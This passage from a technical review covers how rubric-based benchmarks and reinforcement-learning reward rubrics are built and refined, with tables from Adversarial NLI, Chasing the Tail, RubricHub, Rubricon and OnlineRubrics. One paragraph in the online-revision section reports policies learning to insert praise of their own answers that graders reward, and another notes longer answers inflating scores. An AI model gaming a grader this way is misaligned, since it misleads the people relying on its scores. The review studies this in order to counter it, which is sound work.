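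Some teams change the order in which they test the prompt and write the rubric. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) had annotators chat with a model and then write a last message with instructions for it to follow. They kept the prompt only if the model's reply broke an instruction, and the same annotator wrote a rubric of up to 20 criteria. *TutorBench* (Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, 2025), a test of tutoring for high-school students, had teachers and other subject experts write an ideal reply to a student and turn it into criteria before five models answered and a grader scored their answers.

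An expert who writes the rubric after seeing the model fail may focus it too heavily on that one mistake. If the rubric comes first, a faulty criterion lowers the models' scores and so helps the prompt qualify. The *TutorBench* procedure is also close to selecting a hard subset, since it filters finished samples without rewriting them against the models.

Models can also draft the prompts. For *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of long conversations, one model planned a conversation, a second played the user and a third, picked at random from six, replied. If the planner detected a failure before the turn limit, it saved the conversation for a person to edit. Otherwise, the system discarded the conversation. Human annotators then checked that each saved conversation was realistic and that the models had failed "reasonably", using examples of unfair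 failures as a guide.

### What different rules let in

Suppose experts write 1,000 drafts. The model fails 10% of the time on 800 of them, half the time on 160, and 90% of the time on 40. The table shows how many drafts of each kind would pass under each of five rules. The figures for the last rule assume five models that have these same failure rates and fail independently.

| Rule | Easy drafts kept (of 800) | Middling drafts kept (of 160) | Hard drafts kept (of 40) | Total |
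|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, which fails | 80 | 80 | 36 | 196 |
| Five attempts, at least one fails | 328 | 155 | 40 | 523 |
| Five attempts, all fail | 0 | 5 | 24 | 29 |
| Five attempts, two or three fail | 65 | 100 | 3 | 168 |
| Five models, at least three fail | 7 | 80 | 40 | 127 |

With a single attempt, about 40% of the accepted prompts are ones the model usually answers well. Asking for at least one failure in five raises this share. Requiring five failures removes the easy prompts but leaves only 29 of the 1,000 drafts, most of them so hard that every answer in a rollout group might fail. The fourth rule is the best of these for training with GRPO, which needs answers of differing quality, but it rejects nearly all the hard drafts that would be useful for testing.

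Rewording a prompt gives the model another chance to fail, just as rerunning it does. If the model fails at random 10% of the time, an expert who tries ten slightly different wordings has a 65% chance of seeing at least one failure, even if none of the changes made the prompt harder. A developer can catch most of these cases by rerunning the wording that produced the failure several times before accepting it.

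The several-models rule looks good in the table because the figures treat model failures as independent. Real models share training data and habits, so they tend to fail on the same prompts.

### Adversarial NLI and Dynabench

The method is older than rubric rewards. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used it for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a passage makes a statement definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Crowd workers received a passage and one of these three labels, and had to write a statement that fit the label but that the model would label differently. After each try they saw the probability the model gave each label. They had up to five tries in the first round and ten in later rounds. Two other people then checked each statement the model had mislabeled, and a third broke ties.

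After each round, the team used the new examples to train a stronger model, which the workers then tried to defeat. The percentages in the second and third columns are shares of all the examples that workers wrote.

| Round and target | Apparent model errors | Confirmed model errors | Share of apparent errors confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: BERT | 29.68% | 18.33% | 62% |
| 2: RoBERTa ensemble | 16.59% | 8.07% | 49% |
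| 3: RoBERTa ensemble, retrained | 17.47% | 8.60% | 49% |

The first two rounds used only Wikipedia passages, and the third added news, fiction and other kinds of text. The confirmed rate on Wikipedia passages alone fell further in that round, to 6.92%.

From round 1 to round 2, confirmed errors fell by more than half, but unconfirmed ones fell by only a quarter, from 11.35% to 8.52% of examples. The model had improved and the workers presumably had not, so a larger share of the apparent failures were workers' mistakes or disputed cases. Expert rubrics should have the same problem. As the model gets stronger, checking has to become stricter just to keep the share of false failures constant.

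In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) turned the procedure into a public platform with four tasks: inference, question answering, sentiment and hate speech. They report confirmed error rates from 33% for inference to 44% for hate speech. The inference rate is much higher than the 9.52% that Nie and colleagues report across their three rounds, even though those rounds supplied nearly all of the same examples, so the two teams probably counted differently.

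All four tasks have short answers that are easy to mark right or wrong. Kiela and colleagues acknowledged that it would be harder to tell whether a model had been fooled if it wrote free text, and suggested asking the annotator whether the text was good enough. A rubric with a pass mark is a more detailed way to judge this, but the developer has to choose the mark.

### The rules in current expert datasets

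Developers set that mark in different ways for three more datasets. *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026) kept a clinical scenario only if three leading models averaged below 0.60 on its rubric. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) discarded or heavily modified research questions on which OpenAI's internal models scored highly. *Xpertbench* (ByteDance's Seed research team, 2026) relies more on the experts' judgment of what is difficult for models.

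| Source | Admission rule | Prompts | Best reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | One model breaks an instruction in its last reply | 1,645 | 77.9% of prompts with every criterion met (GPT-5) |
| Sirdeshmukh and colleagues | At least three of six models fail | 273 | 41.4% of conversations passed (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Srinivasa and colleagues | At least three of five models score under 50% | 1,490 | 55.7% of weighted credit (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
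| Ismail and colleagues | Three models average below 0.60 | 5 | 47% of weighted credit (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| Wang and colleagues | OpenAI's internal models do not score highly | 60 published | 25% on the research questions, with 7 points of 10 as a pass (GPT-5.2) |
| *Xpertbench* | Experts aim for low pass rates, then a panel of experts selects | 1,346 | 66.2% of weighted credit on 245 tasks (Claude Opus 4.6) |

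The scores are not comparable, because the tasks, the models and the meaning of a pass all differ. But the rules leave different amounts of headroom. If at least three of six models must fail each conversation, the six can't average more than 50%. The *TutorBench* rule allows two of its five models to score full marks on every prompt, as long as the other three stay under 50%. A rule based on the average score can also admit prompts that some models pass. Ismail and colleagues accepted a case of digoxin poisoning on which the models scored 0.60, 0.46 and 0.64, so two of the three reached the threshold even though the average was below it.

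For *XpertBench*, ByteDance recruited researchers and practitioners in fields such as finance, law, education and medicine, and asked them to write tasks from their own work with "low estimated pass rates". Each expert could submit at most three prompts and had to supply a reference answer. An internal panel then looked for prompts that would challenge current models, but required them to be typical, frequent tasks in the profession, not edge cases. A language model drafted the rubric, an expert revised it, and at least one other expert in the field reviewed every criterion. Senior experts spot-checked about 30% of the tasks.

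Each expert could write at most three prompts, so at least 449 people contributed to the 1,346 tasks and no single expert's favourite trick can dominate the dataset. But experts also have to stop just as they are getting to know the model's weaknesses. The two selection aims conflict, because models have probably seen many examples of the most typical tasks. An estimated pass rate may also be wrong. GPT-5.4 scored 84.65% on the finance tasks in the tested subset, while no model reached 50% in engineering and applied science. *Xpertbench* gives no score threshold and names no models that had to fail, so the instructions to experts are closer to a target than to an admission rule.

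Yields are difficult to work out. ByteDance describes its initial pool only as "over 1,000" prompts, though it gives a more precise number for those it kept. Wang and colleagues collected over 200 research questions and published 60, but they held back the rest to check later whether models had trained on the published ones, so 60 in 200 is not a success rate. The best figures are still those from *Adversarial NLI*, where confirmed failures made up between a twelfth and a fifth of what workers wrote.

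OpenAI selected cases less strictly for HealthBench Professional. According to the abstract reproduced by Wizwand, it started from 15,079 candidate conversations and made cases that were difficult for its recent models about 3.5 times as common in the benchmark as in that pool. If 10% of candidates were difficult, for example, 35% of the benchmark would be. This gives less headroom than keeping only failures, but the benchmark can also test whether a model still handles ordinary cases.

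### Prompts that fail for the wrong reason

A model can fail a prompt because the prompt is ambiguous. Suppose a lawyer asks how long a client has to appeal a civil judgment, and writes a rubric that requires 21 days, the usual limit in England. The model answers 30 days, the usual limit in US federal courts. Neither answer is wrong, because the prompt doesn't name a country. Requiring several models to fail won't catch this, since they may all assume the same country. *Benchmark Factory* (2026), a system for building coding benchmarks, had this problem. Engineers reviewed 30 of the tasks it accepted and rated six as poor, four of them because they were unclear or left out necessary details. The system's automatic checks can't detect such a task if the missing details lower every model's pass rate alike.

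A reviewer is more likely to notice an unstated assumption, especially if they answer the prompt before reading the rubric. For *LifeVal* (2026), a benchmark of everyday consumer tasks, reviewers had to confirm that each task was possible with the information provided. A model also attempted each task, and a second model attributed each failure to the rubric, the prompt, the test environment or the first model. Human reviewers then decided which corrections to make. But if an English lawyer writes a prompt that assumes the client is in England, a second English lawyer may make the same assumption without noticing. Discarding every ambiguous prompt also removes realistic ones, because real users are often vague. It may be better to keep the question about the appeal and reward an answer that asks which country the client is in.

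An expert who runs out of realistic ideas might write a prompt no user would send, such as a request for a contract summary in which every third sentence avoids the letter "e". The model fails, the rubric is correct and two reviewers agree on the verdict, so only a rule about realism, such as ByteDance's requirement of typical tasks, would exclude the prompt. Starting from real material also helps. In the sentiment task on *Dynabench*, workers who edited a sentence from an actual review produced more varied language than those who invented one.

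But a rule that favours typical tasks can exclude rare cases that matter a great deal. One of Ismail and colleagues' scenarios is a ruptured aortic aneurysm at a hospital with no vascular surgeon. Most doctors will seldom face this, but a bad answer could kill the patient. A developer could admit such cases separately, with an expert's explanation of why they matter, and limit their number so that they don't crowd out everyday requests in training.

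**Prompts that defeat one model can be easier for others.** BERT scored zero on the first test set of *Adversarial NLI* because the set contained only statements that had fooled it. RoBERTa, trained on the same two standard datasets, scored 47.6%, compared with about 33% for guessing. Many of the statements were therefore hard for BERT in particular. Wang and colleagues expect their benchmark to be biased against OpenAI's models for the same reason, although GPT-5.2 still had the best overall results.

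Requiring models from several developers to fail removes most of these prompts. This requirement is clearly right for a benchmark that compares models, but it can be a mistake for training. If the policy fails on a prompt and another model succeeds, the success is evidence that the task is possible and the rubric can be met, so the prompt may be ideal for training the policy. The requirement discards such prompts and keeps ones that nobody has shown to be answerable.

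**An answer the expert can't judge.** A physicist gets a long derivation from the model that ends in a different result from hers, and she can't find an error. If only failures count toward her quota, she has a reason to assume there is one. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a set of programming tasks, has a useful safeguard. Before running a task five times against Claude Opus 5, the task's author must have solved the problem, and that solution must score 100% on the task's own tests while the unchanged code scores 0%. The rubric equivalent would be to check that the reference answer meets every positive criterion. This would expose an impossible or self-contradictory rubric, but not a wrong reference answer, which would get full marks on a rubric derived from it.

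Independent review catches more of these errors. Every research question in *FrontierScience* had at least two reviews, and the team discarded a question if its writer and a reviewer could not agree. But this rule also removes questions on which good experts differ, and they differ often. When Srinivasa and colleagues had three experts grade the same answers, average agreement on individual criteria was only 0.75.

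Reviewers can also share the author's view of what a good answer must contain. On a scenario about pre-eclampsia in a patient with severe asthma, the three models that Ismail and colleagues tested scored 0.07, 0.07 and 0.12. All three missed 33 of the scenario's 38 most heavily weighted criteria, compared with 22 of 70 in the other four scenarios. One of those criteria concerns labetalol, a blood-pressure drug that can narrow the airways. The models advised against it, while the rubric required them to call it a relative contraindication and weigh the benefits against the risk. A second clinician had reviewed the rubric, so the models may have reasoned badly. But a score this low could also come from a rubric that accepts only one line of reasoning, and the scenario meets the rule of an average below 0.60 in either case.

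The study also sends a verdict back to the clinician when at least two of three automated graders disagree with it. This can correct a misread answer, but it doesn't test whether the criteria are right, because the graders apply them as written. A more direct test would be to give a new expert the model's answer and the reference answer, unlabelled and without the rubric, and ask which is better. If the expert prefers the model's answer, the prompt shouldn't count as a failure until someone has worked out why. If the expert can't tell which is better, the developer has no sound basis for admitting the prompt, even if the model scored very low.

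## Rewriting criteria before training by comparing strong answers

A developer can also keep the existing prompts and rewrite their rubrics. The usual method is to collect strong answers that a rubric scores alike, identify how they differ, and turn the difference into a criterion. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the main theoretical argument for starting from strong answers, which is that reward errors on the best answers harm training most.

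### Why mistakes near the top cost the most

Training has two aims that pull against each other: to earn a high reward, and to keep the policy close to the model it started from. Developers often combine the two by maximizing the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities for different answers have moved from the starting model's. A small β makes movement cheap. This objective has an exact solution:

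new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

Optimal training therefore reweights the answers that the starting model could already write. With β = 0.1, it increases the weight of an answer with a reward of 1.0 by 2.7 times as much as that of an answer with 0.9, and by 148 times as much as that of an answer with 0.5. Most of the weight ends up on the highest-scoring answers, so if the rubric ranks those wrongly, the policy learns to write the wrong ones. Mistakes among low-scoring answers hardly matter because the policy will rarely write any of them.

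To make this exact, Zhang and colleagues write f for the function that turns an answer's true quality into the reward it receives. Their Theorem 1 rests on two assumptions. The true quality of the starting model's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so an answer's quality equals the share of the starting model's answers that it beats. The rewards are spread in the same way, so f can put answers in the wrong order but can't bunch them together. Under these assumptions the KL divergence depends only on β, whatever mistakes the rubric makes, and the trained policy's win rate against the starting model is

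win rate = ∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1))

Here u is a reward and f⁻¹(u) is the true quality of the answers that receive it. At β = 0.1, the policy puts about 63% of its probability ((e¹⁰ − e⁹)/(e¹⁰ − 1)) on the tenth of answers with the highest rewards, and less than 1% on the bottom half.

The table gives the win rates that follow from the formula for several kinds of mistake. An untrained policy would score 50%.

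| How the rubric ranks the answers | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| Bottom half in reverse order | 89.8% | 98.0% |
| Top half in reverse order | 59.5% | 52.0% |
| Top tenth in reverse order | 89.0% | 91.9% |
| Top tenth correct, everything else in reverse order | 64.2% | 97.4% |
| Worst tenth placed above all the others | 36.8% | 8.7% |

Reversing the bottom half barely lowers performance, while reversing the top half lowers it by 30 points or more, as expected from the argument. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that a reward which ranks only the top tenth correctly is nearly as good as a perfect one. That holds at β = 0.02, but at β = 0.1 such a reward loses 26 points, so the conclusion depends on how strongly training optimizes the reward.

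The last row is the worst in the table, and it is not among the cases they plot. The exponential in the formula depends on the reward an answer receives, not its true quality, so mistakes are dangerous where the rubric gives high scores. A few bad answers with full marks do much more harm than some confusion among good ones. A developer who compares only strong answers will not find bad answers that received full marks.

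### Where the assumptions fail

Rubric scores routinely violate the second assumption because different answers can get the same score. Suppose a rubric gives full marks to the best tenth of answers and ranks the rest correctly. No matter how strongly training optimizes for this score, the policy ends up sampling evenly from that tenth, and its win rate levels off at 95%. In theory, a saturated rubric therefore stops further improvement but does not make the policy worse. A decline requires criteria or grading errors that put answers in the wrong order.

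Real scores also tend to cluster. If every answer to a prompt scores between 0.85 and 0.90, then at β = 0.1 the best answer gains a factor of only 1.65 over the worst, and the top tenth of answers gets far less than 63% of the probability. A refined rubric that spreads the scores more widely will move the policy further at the same β, and may look better for that reason alone. The theorem rules this out by assuming that the two rubrics' score distributions match.

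The theorem also assumes that equally good answers get equal rewards, because f is a function of quality. A rubric that favors long answers violates this assumption. The exponential weighting still applies, but the policy may then increase its reward by writing longer answers, which the formula doesn't describe.

Actual training also stops well short of the optimum. The experiments used a KL coefficient of 0.01. If that were β in the formula, the optimal policy would put 63% of its probability on the best 1% of answers, but only about 15% of 16-answer groups contain even one of those answers. The theorem is more useful for identifying which mistakes matter than for predicting win rates.

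### Turning a tie into a criterion

The starting model seldom writes answers good enough to illustrate the top of the scale, so Zhang and colleagues took such answers from stronger models. This can hurt results with a conventional reward model, which learns from pairs of answers to predict which one a judge will prefer. When they trained one on answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro rather than the starting model, the resulting policy's win rate on health prompts fell from 26.8% to 22.4%, and its HealthBench score fell from 0.304 to 0.280. They suspect that reward models trained on another model's answers pick up superficial features of the writing. A written criterion such as "recommends urgent imaging" is much less prone to this problem because it applies the same way to any model's answer.

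The procedure has five steps:

1. A language model writes an initial rubric from the prompt alone.
2. The grader scores a pool of answers from strong models.
3. The rubric-writing model receives the two highest-scoring answers, along with the prompt and the current rubric.
4. It identifies what separates the two answers and changes the rubric to reflect this, by adding, rewording, splitting or deleting criteria.
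5. The grader scores the pool again with the new rubric, and the process repeats from step 3.

The instructions tell the model that the current rubric can't separate high-quality answers, and suggest that a model should fail about half of the criteria. They don't indicate which answer is better. After the last round, the rubric stays fixed throughout training.

One example prompt asks for the likely diagnosis of a girl with repeated pain at the inner corner of her eye and a history of using decongestants, who now has chills, double vision and a congested optic disc. Two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro identify a cavernous sinus thrombosis, an infected blood clot behind the eyes, and call it an emergency. Both score 18 out of 20. The refined rubric has 27 points, including 2 new points for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis and 1 for noting that other cranial nerves may be affected. The first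 answer earns all three of these points and the second earns none, so the scores become 25 and 22. Average headroom rises only from 10% to 13%, but the rubric now distinguishes between the two answers.

Most doctors would probably accept the imaging criterion, even though the prompt asked only for a diagnosis. The grading is less convincing. As printed, the first answer never connects the eye pain and decongestants to a sinus infection, which is worth 3 points in both rubrics, and it mentions no cranial nerve except the sixth, yet it gets credit for both. The printed answers may be shortened, and the full text may have earned the points. If it did not, the refined scores should be 21 and 22, which makes the second answer better.

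### Results in training

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on 5,000 health prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. GPT-4.1 wrote and refined the rubrics, and a smaller version of it graded the answers during training. In the final evaluation, GPT-4.1 compared the trained model's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, the finished version of the same model. To test whether the quality of the answers compared during refinement matters, the team drew pairs from a weaker model (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite), from a stronger one (Gemini 2.5 Pro), and from a pool of 16 leading models.

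The last two columns show how often the rubric scores agreed with GPT-4.1 about which of two answers was better. The strong pairs came from Qwen3-8B and the weak pairs from the untrained base model.

| Rubric | Win rate | HealthBench | Accuracy, strong pairs | Accuracy, weak pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial, from the prompt only | 21.7% | 0.300 | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| Refined on one pair, weaker model | 22.4% | 0.291 | 42.2% | 67.9% |
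| Refined on one pair, stronger model | 26.5% | 0.316 | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Refined on four pairs, stronger model | 31.4% | 0.335 | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Refined on four pairs, 16 models | 34.4% | 0.351 | 47.9% | 69.8% |

The comparison between the second and third rows is the most informative, because only the source of the answers changed. Refining on a pair from the stronger model raised both measures, while a pair from the weaker model barely improved training results. In finance, the full procedure also raised the win rate from 37.2% to 49.6% and the PRBench score from 0.269 to 0.302. On general prompts, it raised the win rate from 31.3% to 39.7%.

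Refinement also delayed over-optimization. In longer runs on health and finance prompts, policies trained on the initial rubrics, or on rubrics refined with one pair, peaked early and then declined quickly in win rate and benchmark score. Policies trained on rubrics refined with four diverse pairs declined only late in the run.

GPT-4.1 was deliberately used as both writer and judge to remove disagreements between the two, so any change in the win rate must come from the answers used in refinement. But the win rate then partly measures how well the policy has learned GPT-4.1's preferences. HealthBench is a better check because physicians wrote its criteria. The relative gain on HealthBench is 17%, compared with 58% for the win rate. Some of the HealthBench gain could come from longer answers, which tend to score higher.

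The accuracy figures are harder to interpret because ties count as errors. A rubric that ties 40% of pairs can't exceed 60%, so the best rubric wasn't necessarily worse than chance, even though it agreed with the judge on fewer than half of the strong pairs. The new criteria raised accuracy by 7.6 points, from 40.3% to 47.9%, but breaking ties on 15% of the pairs at random would have raised it by 7.5, because half of those would go the right way. The HealthBench scores are evidence that the new criteria were better than random, since random criteria should not make a policy do better on physicians' rubrics. Accuracy also doesn't track the training results closely. The rubrics with the best results were slightly less accurate on strong pairs than the runners-up, though a gap of 1.3 points on about 1,000 pairs could be chance.

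### Making criteria harder at scale

*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) built a similar step into an automatic process that wrote rubrics for about 110,000 prompts. Several models first draft criteria using a sample answer and a list of principles, and another step merges the drafts. The last step, called difficulty evolution, gives a model two high-scoring answers and asks for stricter criteria. A rubric that checks whether code is correct might gain a check that the code handles a particular edge case within a set time limit. Unlike the procedure in *Chasing the Tail*, this step only adds criteria, so the saturated ones stay.

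To measure the contribution of each step, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on rubrics from successive stages:

| Rubrics | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| One model, simple instructions | 60.9 | 71.7 |
| With a sample answer and principles | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| With drafts from several models merged | 65.0 | 75.6 |
| With difficulty evolution | 66.2 | 79.5 |

On HealthBench, the harder criteria accounted for 1.2 points of the 5.3-point total gain, less than half as much as showing the model a sample answer while it drafted. On the second medical benchmark, they accounted for 3.9 of 7.8 points. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of harder criteria from the effect of having more criteria.

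Even the large model Qwen3-235B averages only about 0.6 on the finished rubrics, which leaves plenty of headroom. Li and colleagues take this as confirmation that the criteria remain challenging, though faulty criteria would also lower the average. Whether a new criterion rewards or penalizes also matters. When the rubrics also contained penalties for mistakes, the HealthBench score fell from 66.2 to 63.2, which the team attributes to the grader's low accuracy on negative criteria. With such a grader, a developer would do better to reward an answer for including the imaging than to penalize one for omitting it.

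### Bad answers that score well

The worst case in the table of win rates was a rubric that ranks bad answers above good ones. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) deliberately searches for bad answers that a rubric would score highly. In its negative probing step, a model is given the current rubric and writes the weakest plausible answer that still meets every criterion. A second reviewer, which sees the prompt and the answer but not the rubric, lists concrete defects. A further model call turns the defects that the rubric misses into new criteria. A companion step applies the same process to an answer meant to be excellent, to find what an expert would still consider missing.

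In one prompt, a person in a Nigerian village asks whether lidocaine, a local anesthetic, is available there or whether a traditional remedy would do. The first rubric covered availability, trained staff and the dangers of home treatment. Negative probing added a criterion on warning signs, such as heavy bleeding or trouble breathing, that call for urgent care at a larger facility regardless of local supply. An answer could have met every earlier criterion without mentioning these signs.

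*Rubricon* also filters what it adds. For each prompt it collects answers from a strong model and a weak one, and calculates

edge = share of strong answers that meet the criterion − share of weak answers that meet it

It deletes a criterion if the edge falls below −0.10, or if a model judges that an evasive or weak answer could satisfy it. Tkachenko and colleagues then ranked the same eight answers to each prompt using the generated rubrics and expert-written ones, and measured the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means they are identical.

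| Stage | Average correlation with expert rubrics | Criteria per rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Best of five drafts | 0.364 | 20.6 |
| After adding criteria from the other drafts | 0.362 | 23.9 |
| After checking for missed instructions | 0.362 | 24.6 |
| After negative probing | 0.388 | 28.3 |
| After probing a good answer for omissions | 0.395 | 31.0 |
| After deletions | 0.408 | 26.7 |

Negative probing gave the largest improvement of any single step, and a second round of additions and deletions raised the correlation to 0.428. Pooling all five drafts gave 0.402 with more than 100 criteria, so adding criteria selectively helped more than adding many. Even the best of these correlations is moderate. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.739 on held-out HealthBench prompts when trained with these rubrics, and 0.708 when trained with those of a rival method. This comparison tests the whole process, so it doesn't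 show how much negative probing contributed.

The filter is a limited check on headroom because it compares strong answers from GPT-5.1 with weak ones from Llama-3.1-8B, a small and much older model. A criterion that separates the two may still be saturated among leading models. The filter also keeps any criterion that neither model meets, whether it is demanding or just wrong, because an edge of zero is enough to pass.

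### Better, or only different?

Any two answers differ in many ways, so a model told to find a difference will find one. Suppose that one answer to the headache prompt recommends imaging and the other explains the possible causes more clearly. A rubric-writing model could turn either difference into a criterion, and either would break the tie. *Chasing the Tail* and *RubricHub* both withhold which answer is better, which stops the model from inventing reasons to justify a given verdict. But it also means that only the model's own judgment ties the new criterion to quality.

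*Rubricon* contains a case where this went wrong. A user writes that a friend has eaten peanuts, has a swollen throat and is struggling to breathe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 replied that this is anaphylaxis, while Gemini 2.5 Flash said that it could be. Claude's answer scored higher on the physicians' rubric, 0.338 to 0.208, and at first it also scored higher on the generated rubric. Then the process added a criterion, taken from another draft, against stating with certainty that the condition is or isn't anaphylaxis. Claude's answer failed it and Gemini's passed, which reversed the ranking. The criterion was clear, easy to grade and separated two decent answers, but it rewarded hedging in an emergency. The filter later removed it. Over all eight answers, the correlation with the physicians' ranking fell from 0.613 to 0.420 after the additions and rose to 0.925 after the deletions, though a correlation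 based on eight answers can change a lot with a single answer.

Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, tested more directly whether meeting a model-written criterion makes an answer better. They had three models write rubrics for 105 HealthBench prompts, working from the prompts alone. GPT-5.6-Terra then edited its own answers to those prompts, changing as little as possible, until each answer met every criterion in the generated rubric. The team counted how many of the physicians' criteria the edited answers met that the originals had missed. Edits based on Claude Opus 5's rubrics gained 11% of these missed criteria, while the gain from the other two models' rubrics was not distinguishable from zero.

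When a model instead rewrote an answer to fail the whole generated rubric, the answer no longer met 55% to 70% of the physicians' criteria it had met before. The models could evidently list most of what a decent answer needs, but not what a good answer still lacked.

The team also edited answers for one criterion at a time. For 82% to 87% of the generated criteria that the original answer failed, the edit changed no verdict on the physicians' rubric, compared with 47% to 57% of those it already met. This is discouraging because only unmet criteria provide headroom. If the pattern holds for refined rubrics, most of the headroom a model adds to an already strong answer has little to do with what physicians asked for.

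This test is not conclusive. A physician's rubric is incomplete, so a criterion missing from it can still describe a real improvement. The rubric writers saw no answers, and they might have written better criteria after comparing strong ones. The policies that *Chasing the Tail* improved were also much weaker at the start. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 0.172 on HealthBench before training and had a great deal to gain from ordinary advice. Model-written refinements may therefore work well for a small policy but stop adding anything useful as the policy approaches the level of the model that writes them.

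### Experts who read the answers

A human expert could take over the step that requires judgment. The developer would still score a pool of strong answers and pick pairs that the rubric ties near the top. The expert would read each pair without knowing which model wrote each answer, say which is better and why, and then write that reason as a criterion. If the difference doesn't matter, the expert can leave the tie alone, an option that the instructions in *Chasing the Tail* and *RubricHub* don't give the model. This takes much more of a specialist's time. Tkachenko and colleagues suggest a compromise in which experts review and improve rubrics drafted by a model.

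There is good evidence that reading answers changes people's criteria. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), a study of people writing checks for language model output, participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they also had to grade outputs to work out their criteria. They wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output. The paper's term for this is criteria drift. The finding supports revising a rubric after reading answers, although the additions came from bad answers, not from close comparisons between good ones.

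Reading outputs can also narrow a rubric. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) had domain experts and lay users review outputs, and they too added and refined criteria. But some themes came up less often afterwards, perhaps because the outputs had drawn attention away from them. The study doesn't establish how much of the change came from understanding the task better and how much from reacting to the examples. A developer can limit the influence of particular examples by showing experts answers from several models and having them add to the original rubric instead of starting again.

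A rubric that relies on one expert's answer carries the same risk. Tkachenko and colleagues tried turning the differences between a model's answer and an expert's into criteria. They dropped this step because it made the expert's particular choices into requirements, which could penalize other correct solutions.

*CLR-voyance* (Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues, 2026), a project on decisions about hospital patients, comes closest to measuring expert revision. Four physicians first compared pairs of model answers without knowing their source. They then reviewed model-written rubrics for 230 cases, marking each criterion as suitable or not and editing, adding or removing criteria.

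| | Orthopedic surgeons | Family physicians | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments on criteria | 1,136 | 1,360 | 2,496 |
| Criterion relevant | 83.1% | 94.0% | 89.1% |
| Criterion modified | 3.4% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Criterion added | 2.7% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

The physicians rejected about nine criteria for every one they added. Their main contribution was removing criteria that didn't belong, which can lower headroom as easily as raise it. The low rate of additions may not carry over to other rubrics, because the model that drafted these had access to the patient's later records, including what the care team did next. Physicians in the two specialties also edited very differently. The family physicians changed and added nothing, which could mean that the rubrics for their cases were better or that they were more willing to accept a reasonable draft. All the edits concerned clinical content rather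 than style or communication.

Experts can comment on a text instead of writing the criteria themselves. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) has a system learn a rubric from the comments experts leave in the margins. For research proposals, the rubric grew from five items to nine. On average, texts revised using the learned rubrics met more of the experts' reference criteria than texts revised using the initial rubrics or none. The learned rubrics covered more of what the experts cared about, but with somewhat lower precision. Commenting on a strong answer is closer to experts' usual work than drafting checkable statements, so this may be a practical way to get their judgment into a rubric.

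There seems to be no published test of the full procedure. Such a test would involve training two policies on the same prompts, one with the experts' original rubrics and one with the versions they revised after reading strong answers, and then having other experts compare the results blind. The case for expert revision therefore currently rests on studies of how people write criteria and on training results from rubrics that models revised.

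## Rewriting criteria while the policy trains

A rubric revised before training fits the answers that models write at that point, but the policy's answers soon change. Some developers therefore keep revising the rubric during training. Each training step can produce hundreds of new answers, far more than an expert could read in time, so developers have a language model rewrite the criteria. Their methods differ mainly in how they treat the old criteria.

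### Adding criteria to a human-written rubric

OnlineRubrics, the method of Rezaei and colleagues, keeps every human-written criterion and adds new ones at each training step. For each prompt in the batch:

1. The current policy writes eight answers and a control model writes eight more. The control is either the model as it was before training or the policy from the previous step.
2. Another model, o3-mini, compares the answers in eight pairs. It looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria.
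3. A further call merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. The grader scores the current answers on the human and the new criteria together, and GRPO updates the policy.

The new criteria last for one step. When the same prompt comes up again, the comparison starts from the human rubric alone. A bad criterion can therefore do little damage, but the model has to generate a good one again each time.

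One aim of rewriting criteria during training is to catch flaws that emerge as the policy trains. Policies trained on rubrics have learned to add praise for their own responses, such as a statement that the advice below is the most relevant, and graders sometimes give credit for it. An expert who writes a rubric in advance is unlikely to think to penalize this.

Rezaei and colleagues justify adding criteria by deriving a limit on the error in the policy update. They assume that an answer's true value is a weighted sum over a complete set of criteria, only some of which are in the rubric. The update computed from the rubric then differs from the ideal update by at most the typical size of the policy's gradient times the total weight of the missing criteria. Each missing criterion that the method finds lowers this limit.

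The limit doesn't account for the error from including a criterion that doesn't belong in the complete set. It is also loose, because the error in the proof depends on how much the missing part of the reward varies, and weight only sets the maximum for that variation. For a single prompt, leaving out a criterion that all answers meet therefore adds no error, whatever its weight. The criteria worth adding are those on which the current answers differ, and comparing pairs of answers is a direct way to find them.

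Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 general prompts and, in separate runs, on 1,864 expert problems. The AlpacaEval column below comes from the general runs, and the other two columns come from the expert runs. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Criteria added to the human rubric | AlpacaEval win rate | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Expert rubric score | GPQA accuracy |
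|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (static) | 46.4% | 28.0% | 39.2 | 36.2% |
| From single answers by the starting model | 48.1% | 29.4% | 40.9 | 33.6% |
| From pairs, control is the starting model | 54.0% | 31.5% | 41.4 | 37.6% |
| From pairs, control is the previous step's policy | 55.0% | 30.4% | 41.5 | 38.1% |

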